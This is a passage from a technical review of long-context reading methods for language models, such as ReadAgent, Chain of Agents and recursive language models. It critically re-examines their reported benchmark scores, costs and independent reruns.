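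Answering a question used, on average, 63% to 69% as many tokens as the original text contained, and 59% to 64% when the search succeeded. These figures exclude the tokens used to build the tree, which requires the model to read the whole text. Larger segments make the tree shallower and the search shorter, but each summary leaves out more. On QuALITY, segments of 1,000 tokens generally worked better than segments of 500. Putting more summaries under each node also improved accuracy until it levelled off.

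### ReadAgent's gists and pages

*A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReadAgent, which replaced the tree with a flat list. ReadAgent first divides the text into pages. The model reads up to 600 words at a time and chooses a natural place to pause, such as a change of scene, at least 280 words in. It then shortens each page to a gist. The prompt uses the word "shorten" because "summarize" tended to make the model reorganise the text. ReadAgent then puts all the gists, in order and with page numbers, into one prompt with the question.

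The model can then retrieve pages in full, selecting them either all at once (the parallel version) or one at a time (the sequential version). In the sequential version, it reads each page in place of its gist before selecting another or stopping. The final prompt contains the whole story in condensed form, except for a few pages at full length.

QuALITY is a fair test of ReadAgent because its longest article, at 5,967 words, fits in the 8,000-token window of PaLM 2-L, the main model in the study. On 2,086 questions, a single pass over the full text scored 85.8%, parallel ReadAgent 86.9% and sequential ReadAgent 87.2%. The gists alone scored 77.5%. The best gain over the single pass was 1.3 points, or 28 questions, and it depended on the page settings. Parallel ReadAgent fell from 86.8% to 85.7%, just below the single pass, when pages were of equal length instead of ending at natural breaks.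 It also scored 85.7% with pages of up to 1,200 words.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's 16,000-token window also held every article. With this model, the single pass scored 73.3%, against 72.1% for sequential ReadAgent and 69.7% for the parallel version. Lee and colleagues did not tune the prompts for this model and ran the test only once. The results from the two models do not clearly show that ReadAgent does better than a single pass when the text fits in the window.

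The gains are much larger on QMSum, a set of questions about meeting transcripts of up to 26,300 words, which Lee and colleagues cut to 6,000 words for the single pass. PaLM 2-L, which again judged the answers, rated 13% of the single-pass answers on the test set as full matches when the prompt contained the start of the transcript and 14% when it contained the end. Sequential ReadAgent reached 50%. Missing text can't explain most of this gap, because the truncated prompts contained about two-thirds of the transcript on average, yet a keyword search that supplied a single page, about 4% of the text, scored 25%. The model seems to have handled a nearly full prompt badly, although it had no such trouble with stories of similar length. The best retrieval baseline scored 45%, 5 points below ReadAgent.

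NarrativeQA contains questions about whole books and film scripts, and its books average about 71,000 words. Lee and colleagues compared ReadAgent only with retrieval because they thought a truncated baseline would mean little at that length. The judge accepted 60.6% of sequential ReadAgent's answers about books and 53.6% of the best retrieval system's. On film scripts the scores were 64.5% and 52.1%. Lee and colleagues also report a 32% gain in the overlap score ROUGE-L on the books, but their scores of 0.226 for ReadAgent and 0.197 for retrieval give a gain of about 15%. Comparing ReadAgent's film-script score, 0.260, with the retrieval score for books does give 32%, so they probably mixed up the two datasets.

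Lee and colleagues say that ReadAgent extends the effective context length by up to 20 times, a figure that is a compression ratio. On the books, the gists and full pages together take up about 5% of the original words, so a text 20 times as long fits in the same space. On QuALITY the ratio is about 3.5. Neither ratio measures how well the model understands a longer text compared with a shorter one, and the method stops working when the gists no longer fit in the window.

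The method also processes more text than a single pass if there is only one question, because the model has to read the whole text at least twice to divide and shorten it. On QuALITY, which has about nine questions per article, ReadAgent reused the gists and read up to five full pages per question. It processed 7.5 million words in total, compared with 8.7 million for repeated single passes.

Lee and colleagues objected that the upper levels of MemWalker's tree keep little detail, so a model that needs facts from the beginning and the end of a book has to go from one leaf up to the root and back down to another. They also considered the method unreliable. They rebuilt MemWalker with PaLM 2-L, and it scored 66.7% on QuALITY, 19 points below a single pass by the same model and 4 points below a keyword search that returned one page. In 11.7% of cases the search never finished. Even if all of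 those searches had produced the right answer, the score would have been only 78.4%.

A rival's reconstruction of MemWalker may understate its performance, but the MemWalker paper reported a similar failure rate, 8.6%, and a similar QuALITY score with Stable Beluga 2. The paper predicted that the method would become more effective as models got better at reasoning. The stronger model in the reconstruction gained nothing from the tree, while a single pass over the same articles had become much more accurate.

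### The chain of workers

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Agents*, had the model read everything in order and pass notes along. The program splits the input into chunks *c*₁ to *c*ₗ. Worker *i* receives its chunk, the question *q* and the message from the worker before it, and writes an updated message:

*m*ᵢ = Worker(*m*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ, *q*), with *m*₀ empty

After the last chunk, a manager call answers the question from the final message alone. When the last worker answered directly instead, the score on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, fell from 37.1 to 26.8.

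Attention, the operation in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, takes less computation in the chain than in a single pass. A single pass over *n* tokens makes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons, because the first token attends to one position, the second to two and so on. A chunk of *k* tokens takes *k*(*k* + 1)/2, and there are *n*/*k* chunks, so the chain takes about *nk*/2. For 200,000 tokens in chunks of 8,000, the chain makes about 25 times fewer comparisons. This calculation leaves out the instructions and messages that every worker reads, and the computation that grows only linearly with length. It is also a poor guide to price or speed, since the chain still reads all *n* tokens and each worker has to wait for the one before.

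Zhang, Sun and colleagues used two PaLM 2 models, text-bison and text-unicorn, with 8,000-token windows, and Gemini Ultra with a 32,000-token window. The table shows how many points the chain gained over a single pass with the same model. The chain's workers had 8,000-token windows with every model. The last two columns compare the same Gemini chain with single passes limited to 8,000 and 32,000 tokens.

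| Dataset | Average chunks | text-bison | text-unicorn | Gemini, 8,000 | Gemini, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.35 | 8.1 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 9.2 |
| MuSiQue | 2.88 | 10.2 | 12.8 | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| NarrativeQA | 12.45 | 13.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| Qasper (research papers) | 1.12 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 14.5 | 13.4 |
| QuALITY | 1.31 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 23.2 | 22.0 |
| QMSum | 2.57 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
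| GovReport (summaries) | 2.03 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| RepoBench-P (code) | 1.69 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 24.0 | 0.0 |

On the code task, the chain beat Gemini's short single pass, which truncated the input, by 24 points, but the gain disappeared when the single pass could read 32,000 tokens. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose average input fits easily in the longer window, a little over 60% of the gain remained. NarrativeQA inputs average more than 12 chunks, so most of them were still truncated at 32,000 tokens.

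Splitting can't be the main reason for some of the gains that survived. Every input has at least one chunk, so an average of 1.12 chunks means at least 88% of the Qasper inputs went whole to a single worker. For those inputs, one call took notes on the paper with the question in mind, and another answered from the notes. A single-pass baseline would need the same two steps to show what the chain itself adds. Gemini's 22-point gain on QuALITY is even harder to credit to the chain, because text-unicorn gained only 0.4 on the same questions.

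Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tested three Claude 3 models with 200,000-token windows, and reported separate scores for inputs that fit and inputs that did not. The chain raised scores on NarrativeQA inputs that fit from 8.0 to 18.3 for Haiku, from 5.6 to 16.6 for Sonnet and from 7.2 to 24.4 for Opus. These gains were 55%, 79% and 91% of those on truncated inputs. On BookSum, which asks for summaries of whole books, the gains on inputs that fit were between 1.3 and 3.6 points.

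This would be the strongest evidence in the study if the single-pass scores were believable. Opus scored 7.2 with the entire book in its prompt, while the much weaker text-bison scored 12.0 with only 8,000 tokens of it. F1, the word-overlap score used here, penalises long answers even when they are right. The instructions on how to answer came before the whole book in the single pass, but just before a short summary in the chain manager's prompt, so Claude may simply have followed them better in the chain.

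### Two facts in two chunks

The case for the chain is strongest when a question needs facts from different chunks. One HotpotQA question is about the main destination of the space missions that Gary L. Bennett worked on. The first worker finds that Bennett worked on Voyager, Galileo and Ulysses and passes this on. The third worker reads that Ulysses explored the polar regions of the Sun and can connect the two facts because the message it received mentions Ulysses. The manager then answers "Sun". Workers reading in parallel would probably have missed that connection.

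Zhang, Sun and colleagues built two parallel systems to compare with the chain, both on text-bison. In one, each worker answered from its own chunk and a majority vote decided the final answer. In the other, the workers sent useful evidence to a manager. On MuSiQue, the voting system scored 26.7, the manager version 29.4 and the chain 37.1. On HotpotQA, the scores were 43.0, 50.6 and 53.6, a smaller lead for the chain over the manager version.

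But the chain has the same problem if the facts come in the wrong order. If the Ulysses chunk had come first, its worker would not have known that the mission mattered. When the workers read from the last chunk to the first, the MuSiQue score fell to 29.8, barely above the parallel workers' score. A random order scored 34.6 on MuSiQue and, surprisingly, beat the normal order on HotpotQA.

Parallel workers can also answer such questions if they can report more than once, as the theory of communication between workers predicts. LongAgent (2024) gives each chunk to a member agent, and a leader questions the members over several rounds. In LLM×MapReduce (2024), workers return structured notes with a confidence score, which later calls use to settle conflicts.

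*ToM* (2025) retested LongAgent with newer models. On three sets of multi-step questions with inputs averaging 5,000 to 11,000 tokens, which fit easily in GPT-4o's window, LongAgent raised GPT-4o's F1 from 44.3 to 54.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 40.3 to 45.4 on MuSiQue, but left it at 55.2 on HotpotQA. The average gain was 5 points with GPT-4o and 4 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The gain was again larger where the baseline had lost part of the text. On a sample of 100 multiple-choice questions about books averaging 184,000 tokens, too long for GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 45% to 72%.

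*PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared reading in parallel rounds with reading in a chain. Its lead agent sends a question to readers of every chunk at once and uses their findings to write the next question, without seeing the document itself. Li and colleagues trained a lead agent with 4 billion parameters and two chain-like systems on the same HotpotQA data. Across inputs of 7,000 to 896,000 tokens, the parallel system averaged 84.6% and the better chain 78.9%, with a gap of 12 points at the longest length. The chains also lost accuracy when the researchers moved the evidence or changed its order, while the parallel system's accuracy barely changed.

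With a 9-billion-parameter lead agent, the parallel system averaged 86.8%, compared with 80.5% for a single pass by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model with a million-token window. The comparison favours the parallel system, which was trained on HotpotQA. It already led by 4.7 points at 7,000 tokens, where context rot should hardly matter, so most of its 6.3-point average lead has little to do with length. DeepSeek's score fell only from 82.0% at 7,000 tokens to 78.9% at 896,000.

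### How the old systems did with newer models

Chain of Agents lost its lead over a single pass when Joo, Ishida and colleagues (2025) reran it in *Graph of Agents*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on six question sets whose inputs averaged 3,600 to 18,000 tokens. A single pass with a 128,000-token window, large enough to hold the inputs, averaged 47.9 with Llama and 48.8 with Qwen. The chain, with 8,000-token windows, averaged 46.1 and 44.8. It also scored slightly lower than a single pass with an 8,000-token window, even though that pass had to drop the middle of longer inputs.

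The chain's losses were largest on questions supposed to suit it. With Llama, the chain scored 46.6 on HotpotQA, against 64.0 for the 128,000-token single pass, and 24.7 on MuSiQue, against 34.9. But it won on 2WikiMultihopQA with both models, by 9 and 13 points. Joo and colleagues were promoting a rival system, used generic prompts and tested only small models. Their rerun therefore doesn't prove that the chain would lose with a stronger model. Their own system, which groups related chunks and chooses a reading order for each question, beat the whole-input single pass by only 1.3 points with Llama and 0.2 with Qwen.

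Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents*, ran the chain with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-14B. They started with the chunk most similar to the question and kept related chunks close together. On multiple-choice questions about books, this raised GPT-4.1 from 82.8% to 85.1% and GPT-4.1-mini from 65.2% to 70.3%. But in two further experiments, GPT-4.1-mini scored about 73% with the chunks in their normal order, which should have been the same condition as the 65.2% baseline. This 8-point difference is larger than the gain from reordering. Gupta and colleagues reported no single-pass score, so their results don't show whether GPT-4.1 does better with a chain than in a single pass.

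ReadAgent has appeared mostly as a baseline for conversation memory. In *A-MEM* (2025), it answered questions about long dialogues using GPT models and small open models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Its F1 was below 16 out of 100 in all but one of 30 combinations of model and question type. Small models probably write poor gists and choose pages badly. Two of the six sets of scores are also identical, which suggests a copying error. The results are weak evidence of how ReadAgent would do on a book with a current model.

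Unlike MemWalker and ReadAgent, some newer agents do not prepare summaries in advance. The agent in *MEMENTO* (2026) searches the raw text after it receives the question and uses compaction as it goes, with a strategy it learned in training.

*SagaScale* (2026) tested current models on full-length novels and found the same divide as the early studies. Across all questions, a single pass did no better than an agent that searched the novel in several steps, because some novels were too long for the models' context windows. On the novels that fit, the single pass beat the agent by an average of 4.4% and simple one-step retrieval by 10.9%.

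## Recursive language models and their authors' results

The agents of 2023 and 2024 followed reading procedures their developers had fixed in advance. MemWalker always worked down a tree, and Chain of Agents always read from one end of the text to the other. In a recursive language model (RLM), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in December 2025 and last revised in May 2026, the model inspects the input and writes its own procedure. To a user, an RLM behaves like an ordinary model that accepts a prompt of any length and returns text.

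### How the system runs

The harness starts a Python session (the REPL) and stores the whole prompt there as a variable named `context`. It also adds a function, `llm_query`, which sends a piece of text to a language model and returns the reply. It then calls the root model, which at first receives only some facts about the prompt, such as its type, its total number of characters and the lengths of the pieces it comes in.

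The root model replies with code. The harness runs the code, keeps every variable it creates, and adds the code and a shortened copy of any printed output to the root's history. Then it calls the root again. Shortening the output stops the root from filling its context window by printing the whole input. If each turn adds at most *c* tokens and the window holds *K*, the root can take about *K*/*c* turns. With GPT-5's 272,000 tokens and a hypothetical limit of 2,000 per turn, that is 136 turns. One turn can start a loop of thousands of sub-calls, so the limit on turns does not set a fixed limit on how much text the system can read.

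The replies to sub-calls go into variables, and only what the root prints enters its context. In the main experiments the recursion depth is 1, so a sub-call is a plain model call without its own REPL. To finish, the root either writes its answer inside a FINAL marker or names a variable inside a FINAL_VAR marker, and the harness returns that variable's contents. In one run on OOLONG-Pairs, the returned variable held 10,731 pairs of user IDs, of which the root had printed only the first five.

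Some of the worked examples in the root's instructions resemble older systems. One loops through a book section by section and passes notes along, much like Chain of Agents. Another asks the same question about ten chunks and combines the answers in a final call. The instructions also say that a sub-call can take about 500,000 characters, and they encourage the root to check whether a few sub-calls would be enough. An OOLONG input of 131,000 tokens is around that size, so the root could hand nearly all of it to one sub-call, which would be a single pass by a smaller model.

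### The agent that Zhang and colleagues argue against

Many agents can already run code and call other models. To show what is new about recursive language models, Zhang and colleagues describe Algorithm 2, an agent with nearly the same parts, and identify three flaws in its design.

Algorithm 2 puts the user's prompt into the model's context window. It may be able to search outside files, but the prompt has to fit, and the harness has to compact the context when the window fills up. An RLM's root can split the prompt and pass pieces to sub-calls by referring to the variable that holds the prompt, without copying the text into its own window.

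The model in Algorithm 2 also has to write the final answer token by token, which limits its length. An RLM can build a long answer in a variable over several steps.

The remaining flaw is that Algorithm 2 treats running code and calling a model as separate actions. The model has to write each sub-call itself, so it can delegate a handful of tasks but not thousands. In an RLM, the code makes the calls, so a two-line loop can send each line of a file to a sub-call, and a nested loop can do the same for each pair of lines.

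Not every rival has all three flaws. The coding agent that Cao and colleagues tested received a file path, so its input never had to fit in the window. The flaws also matter more on some benchmarks than on others. A 131,000-token OOLONG input fits in GPT-5's window and the answer is only a few words long, so an RLM's main possible advantage over Algorithm 2 on that benchmark is that it can make sub-calls in a loop.

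### An OOLONG question, step by step

Zhang and colleagues print parts of several runs. In one, Qwen3-Coder-480B receives 3,182 unlabelled questions and has to determine whether "description and abstract concept" is a more common category than "numeric value".

The model first counts the lines and prints the first ten. It then writes a function that uses a sub-call to classify one line, and tries it on those ten lines. Some of these lines are the task's instructions, but the sub-calls classify them too, labeling one "numeric value". The test takes 84 seconds. At that speed, classifying all 3,182 questions one after another would take more than seven hours.

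The model switches to batches of 30. In simplified form, the rest of its program is:

```
description = 0
numeric = 0
for each batch of 30, up to about question 1,000:
    labels = llm_query("Classify each of these questions: " + batch)
    for each label in labels:
        if label is "description and abstract concept": description += 1
        if label is "numeric value": numeric += 1
print description, numeric
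```

If a batch causes an error, the program classifies its questions one at a time. This stage of the run used 382 sub-calls, although the loop above needs only 34 without errors. The model correctly concluded that "description and abstract concept" was less common. The whole run cost $0.38. Zhang and colleagues think the model could have found the answer with far fewer sub-calls.

The loop also stops after 1,020 questions, about a third of the input, even though the task forbids estimates. A sample of that size is usually enough to tell which of two categories is more common if their shares differ by about four percentage points. It would be nearly useless for an exact count, where OOLONG gives almost no credit for an answer that is off by ten. So an RLM can answer correctly without reading the whole input.

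In one run on OOLONG-Pairs, Qwen3-Coder finished the hard part of the task but still answered incorrectly. It used sub-calls to classify the entries, found 131 users who met the condition, and built the list of all 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs in a variable. It tried to return the variable but failed. It then checked the list, printed statistics about it, and rebuilt it with new sub-calls five times. When the harness finally prompted for an answer, the root model wrote one itself instead of returning the list, and got it wrong.

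### The main results

The table compares a single pass with a depth-1 RLM, using GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder. An asterisk means some or all inputs exceeded the model's limit. CodeQA, BrowseComp-Plus and OOLONG scores are percentages, with partial credit for numeric answers on OOLONG. OOLONG-Pairs scores are F1.

| Benchmark | Questions | Input (tokens) | GPT-5, single pass | GPT-5, RLM | Qwen3-Coder, single pass | Qwen3-Coder, RLM |
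|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 50 | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0* | 62.0 | 20.0* | 56.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 150 | 6–11 million | 0.0* | 91.3 | 0.0* | 44.7 |
| OOLONG | 50 | 131,000 | 44.0 | 56.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 20 | 32,000 | 0.1 | 58.0 | 0.1 | 23.1 |

The December 2025 version gave GPT-5's RLM score on OOLONG as 56.5, and *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) uses that figure for comparison. The revision lists 56.0, but its text still reports a relative gain of 28.4%, which matches the older score. The half-point difference equals a quarter of the credit for one question, so it doesn't affect the conclusions.

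The RLM scored higher than the single pass in all eight comparisons, by more than 20 points in six of them. On three of the four benchmarks, however, there are reasons to doubt that the single-pass score measures how well the model reads.

### Inputs that did not fit

On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5's window could hold at most about 4.5% of the documents, so it scored zero. The RLM's 91% would still be a very large improvement over the 20% that GPT-5 scored on a random sample of text in the test by Cao and colleagues. Chance can't explain the difference, since a score of 137 out of 150 has a standard error of only 2.3 points. The result shows that GPT-5 can answer questions about a collection far larger than its window when run as an RLM, but not that an RLM reads better than a single pass when both can see the text. A test with fewer documents could show that, but Zhang and colleagues ran theirs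 on only 20 questions.

The setup also made searching easier. The full collection of 100,000 documents includes "hard negatives", which look relevant to a question but do not answer it. Zhang and colleagues filled each set of 1,000 with random documents, so most of the hard negatives for a given question were probably missing. In one run, GPT-5 searched for words from the question, such as "festival", and for guesses from its own knowledge, such as "La Union", a province in the Philippines. Such keyword searches work best when the other documents cover unrelated subjects.

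The RLM did not need to read the whole input. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reading all of it with GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75 per question, while the average RLM run cost $0.99. At those prices, $0.99 would cover just under 4 million input tokens, even if none of it were spent on the root model or on output, and the smallest input is 6 million tokens. Qwen3-Coder scored less than half as much as GPT-5 with the same harness, so much of the result depends on how well the root model searches.

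Only some CodeQA inputs fit in GPT-5's context window. Its single pass scored 24%, about what guessing among four options would give. If questions scored zero whenever their code repositories were too long, this figure understates what the model could do. For example, if 20 of the 50 repositories were too long, random guesses on those questions would add about five correct answers, or 10 points. The recursive model's 38-point gain is about four standard errors, so it is almost certainly more than luck, but nobody can tell how much of it comes from questions whose repositories fit. Zhang and colleagues describe one CodeQA run on a repository of 900,000 tokens. GPT-5 split the repository into parts, used sub-calls to look for clues in each, and used one more sub-call to combine the clues into the correct answer. The run cost $0.27.

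### Answers that were too long to write

OOLONG-Pairs inputs are only 32,000 tokens long and fit easily in GPT-5's context window, yet GPT-5 scored an F1 of 0.1 out of 100 in a single pass. Misreading is an unlikely explanation for a score this low. A model that listed one in every hundred correct pairs, and no wrong ones, would score about 2, so GPT-5 must have listed hardly any correct pairs.

At GPT-5's launch price of $10 per million output tokens, the average cost of $0.16 covers at most 16,000 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. A list of 8,515 pairs, like the one in the failed Qwen3-Coder run, needs several times as many. The cost therefore also suggests that in many cases GPT-5 refused, stopped early or gave a few examples. A fairer baseline would have the single pass name the users who meet each condition and have a script print the pairs. Code alone helps a great deal here,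 since GPT-5 scored 43.9 with the REPL but no sub-calls.

Zhang and colleagues wrote the 20 questions themselves. Ten ask for pairs in which both users meet the same condition, such as having at least one entry about a person or a place, and five of these add a date. The other ten set a different condition for each user, such as exactly one numeric entry for one and at least two types of entry for the other. All 20 use the same six categories. With so few questions, the RLM's score of 58 could have a standard error of up to 11 points, which is much too small to explain the gap.

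When both users in a pair must meet the same condition, each mistake about a user affects every pair that includes that user, so an F1 of 58 is possible even on a task that code can finish without errors. If a system finds 76% of the users who meet the condition, and 76% of the users it finds do meet it, then about 58% of its pairs are correct and it finds about 58% of the correct pairs.

### The 12-point gain on OOLONG

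OOLONG is the fairest of the four comparisons because the whole input fits in the context window and the answers are short. It also has the smallest gains, 12 points with each model.

If we count every answer as right or wrong, 12 points are the difference between 22 and 28 correct answers out of 50. For two independent sets of 50 questions, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.44 × 0.56/50 + 0.56 × 0.44/50) ≈ 0.099,

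or about 10 points. The 95% range for the true gain then runs from about −7 to 31 points. A gain of 12 would be unremarkable even if the two systems were equally good.

This calculation probably overstates the uncertainty in one respect, because both systems answered the same questions. If the RLM got six more questions right and lost none, a difference that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it gained 12 and lost six, the chance would be about 24%. The first case is closer to the results of Zhang and colleagues, who report that the RLM mostly solved the questions its rivals solved, plus others, especially with GPT-5.

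But all 50 questions are about the same two lists, and one list that happened to suit the root's usual program could raise the score on half of them. A pure accident is less likely because Qwen3-Coder gained equally, and Zhang and colleagues saw a third model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, rise from 30% to 38%. Still, all three models presumably answered questions about the same two lists, so their gains are weaker support than three tests on new inputs would be.

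The two systems also received different instructions. The single pass had no system prompt, while the RLM's root had a long one that told it to look through the entire input and think step by step. The harness also kept calling the root until it gave an answer. These differences could matter on OOLONG, where GPT-5 is known to leave some questions unanswered. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the single pass's errors were missing answers.

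### Costs

The next table gives the average cost per question and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation.

| Benchmark | GPT-5, single pass | GPT-5, RLM | Qwen3-Coder, single pass | Qwen3-Coder, RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | $0.13 ± 0.07 | $0.11 ± 0.10 | $0.13 ± 0.08 | $0.92 ± 1.23 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | – | $0.99 ± 1.22 | – | $0.84 ± 0.63 |
| OOLONG | $0.14 ± 0.02 | $0.43 ± 0.85 | $0.06 ± 0.00 | $0.61 ± 0.49 |
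| OOLONG-Pairs | $0.16 ± 0.10 | $0.33 ± 0.20 | $0.05 ± 0.01 | $1.02 ± 0.52 |

Zhang and colleagues say an RLM costs about as much as a single pass, or less. This is roughly true with GPT-5, whose RLM was slightly cheaper on CodeQA and two to three times as expensive on the two OOLONG tasks. Qwen3-Coder's RLM, however, cost 7 times as much as a single pass on CodeQA, 10 times as much on OOLONG and 20 times as much on OOLONG-Pairs. On OOLONG, a vote among ten Qwen3-Coder single passes would have cost about the same as one RLM run, but the comparison doesn't include such a vote.

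On OOLONG, the standard deviation of GPT-5's RLM cost is about twice the average, roughly what 48 runs at $0.26 and two at $4.50 would produce. A typical run is cheap, but a user can't tell beforehand which question will trigger a long series of sub-calls. Roy and colleagues' fixed program avoids this problem because its number of calls is known before it starts.

Running times vary in the same way. The harness made calls one at a time, so a program with 500 sub-calls waited for 500 replies in turn. These waits took up most of the time in the slowest runs. Zhang and colleagues expect that running sub-calls in parallel would remove much of this delay, and they suggest a time limit for the few runs that go on too long.

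### What did not work

Zhang and colleagues list negative results, many of which involve models that made too many sub-calls or had trouble with the harness.

The researchers wrote the root model's instructions and worked examples for GPT-5. With the same instructions, Qwen3-Coder made thousands of sub-calls for basic tasks. They added a warning that sub-calls are expensive and that each should contain about 200,000 characters. The warning's example splits 1,000 lines into groups of five, for 200 calls. Five lines of OOLONG are only a few hundred characters, so the example contradicts the advice. Even with the warning, Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 sub-calls in its correct OOLONG runs, far more than GPT-5.

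Zhang and colleagues used the same instructions for every benchmark and did not tune them for any one. Still, the instructions' example of a 1,000-line list to be processed in small groups looks a lot like an OOLONG input. The results also depend on the examples in the prompt, which makes it hard to separate the value of the design from that of good instructions. Anyone using the system with another model may have to rewrite the instructions.

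Small models had trouble because the root model has to write working code. Qwen3-8B struggled in small-scale trials and tended to make more sub-calls in the runs it got wrong, so Zhang and colleagues trained a version of it for the role. Qwen3-235B-A22B, which reasons at length before it answers, sometimes used up its output limit before it finished writing. The researchers say this is why it gained less on OOLONG than the two main models did.

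The root model has to mark its final answer, but even capable models sometimes marked a plan instead. When Zhang and colleagues collected Qwen3-Coder runs on another benchmark as training data, they found that 16% of the turns misused the FINAL marker and 13% misused the marker for variables. These errors lower an RLM's score even when the sub-calls have read the text correctly, so a better harness or a model trained for the role might score higher than the table shows.

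Zhang and colleagues list the risk of exploding sub-call costs as a limitation of the system, and they consider harder and more natural reading tasks underexplored. Both of their information-dense benchmarks use the same dataset of short questions, one of ten in the synthetic half of OOLONG. Wang found this dataset in the validation split, which Bertsch and colleagues kept separate from the eight datasets meant for testing. The main comparison also leaves out the *Critical Role* transcripts, which are harder to split.

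## Independent reruns of recursive language models

The original RLM tests were small, with 50 questions on OOLONG and 20 on OOLONG-Pairs. In 2026, several other groups ran the system. Some kept the original models and benchmarks, while others tried different models, many more questions, or texts unlike OOLONG's, such as tax law.

### The original models and benchmarks

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) reports the rerun closest to the original experiments. The team, based at Apple, needed an RLM baseline for a rival method. With GPT-5, their RLM scored 59.5% on CodeQA, 86.0% on BrowseComp-Plus and 53.0% on OOLONG. With Qwen3-Coder-480B, it scored 59.8%, 37.1% and 45.7%. Five of these six scores are 2 to 8 points lower than those Zhang and colleagues published, and the other is about 4 points higher.

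A single run on CodeQA's 50 questions can only score a multiple of 2%, so a score such as 59.5% must combine several runs. The CodeQA scores are probably averages over eight runs, since Alizadeh and colleagues generated eight per question for their own method, and 238 correct answers in 400 attempts is exactly 59.5%. Averaging removes much of the random variation between runs, but not the effect of which questions the benchmark happens to include.

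The RLM's scores therefore hold up fairly well, but its lead over a single pass is less certain. Alizadeh and colleagues marked the scores they had reproduced. The single-pass scores are unmarked and match the original figures to the decimal. The RLM's leads on OOLONG, 9.0 points with GPT-5 and 9.7 with Qwen3-Coder, thus come from comparing new RLM runs with old single-pass runs. The scoring also differed, because GPT-5-mini judged the new answers and could accept a different wording of the right answer. This may have added a few points to the RLM's scores but not to the old single-pass scores.

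Alizadeh and colleagues then compared the two methods on about 650 OOLONG questions, 50 at each length from 1,000 tokens to several million, and on all of LongBench-v2, about 500 questions. Below 131,000 tokens, the RLM often scored lower than a single pass. Zhang and colleagues, however, had found the RLM consistently ahead of GPT-5 on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens. The two studies therefore disagree about inputs between about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, a range that covers many of the long documents people give to models.

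### DeepSeek and Kimi at two recursion depths

Wang tested two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Besides the original depth of 1, Wang tried a depth of 2, at which a sub-call could open its own REPL and make further calls. Each condition was run once on 20 questions. The table gives percentages, with the number of correct answers in brackets for S-NIAH.

| Benchmark and model | Single pass | RLM, depth 1 | RLM, depth 2 |
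|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH, DeepSeek | 100 (20) | 85 (17) | 70 (14) |
| S-NIAH, Kimi | 100 (20) | 90 (18) | 90 (18) |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG, Kimi | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

DeepSeek's drop from 100% to 85% on S-NIAH is a difference of three questions. If the two methods were equally reliable, three failures would all come from the same method a quarter of the time. The drop of six questions at depth 2 is harder to attribute to chance, since six failures would all come from the same method only about 3% of the time.

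A fault in the test may explain some of these failures. Wang prints one S-NIAH question that asks for the "special magic numbers for unknown". Questions in this benchmark normally name the word whose number is hidden in the text, so "unknown" looks like a placeholder that the test script never filled in. A model that sees the whole text can still report the one number hidden there, but the root model of an RLM doesn't see the text and might search for "unknown" and find nothing. If the other questions had the same fault, the S-NIAH results are weak evidence about recursion.

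DeepSeek's gain on OOLONG, from 0 to 42.1, is also doubtful because it is at least partly a formatting effect. According to Wang's appendix, DeepSeek found the answers in its single pass but gave them as long explanations, and the scoring rule required a strict form such as "Answer: number". With a more lenient scorer, the single pass might well have scored higher than the RLM. Wang presents the gain in the main text as an RLM rescuing a model that fails on long inputs, and attributes the formatting errors to recursion in the appendix, although the single pass used no recursion.

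Kimi K2's drop from 86.6 to 60.0 is a difference of about five questions. The harness affected this result too. At first, all of Kimi's RLM answers failed because the model wraps its reasoning in tags that the RLM software was not written to handle. Wang added code to remove the tags and reran the test.

The OOLONG inputs were probably very short. Wang allowed lengths from 1,024 to 65,536 tokens but used the first 20 questions in the dataset. The AI company Prime Intellect (2026) points out in *Recursive Language Models: the paradigm of 2026* that the dataset lists its inputs in order of size. Each input comes with 25 questions, so all 20 may be about a single text of around 1,000 tokens. The runs that Wang prints are consistent with this. In one of them, DeepSeek counts four abbreviations and three entities, whereas an input of 131,000 tokens has 3,182 entries. Context rot does not arise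 in a text of around 1,000 tokens, so one would expect a single pass to win.

Wang's timings are more informative because the differences are so large. On S-NIAH, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds per question in a single pass, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Kimi K2 took up to 545.5 seconds at depth 2. Although DeepSeek took longer at depth 2 than at depth 1, it used fewer tokens per S-NIAH question, about 20,100 compared with about 25,200. Wang attributes this to runs that crashed early or got stuck making one sub-call after another.

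Wang found three types of failure in the logs:

- The model answers from memory. Asked about the "magic numbers" in the text, DeepSeek at depth 2 listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics. The faulty question probably invited this.
- The model confuses the REPL with its reply to the user. After more than 20 minutes on an OOLONG question, Kimi K2 at depth 1 returned a Python print statement instead of the number the statement would have printed.
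- The model keeps checking its work. DeepSeek at depth 2 spent over 12 minutes on whether one label was more common than another, and wrote out every classification and tally instead of the short answer the question asked for.

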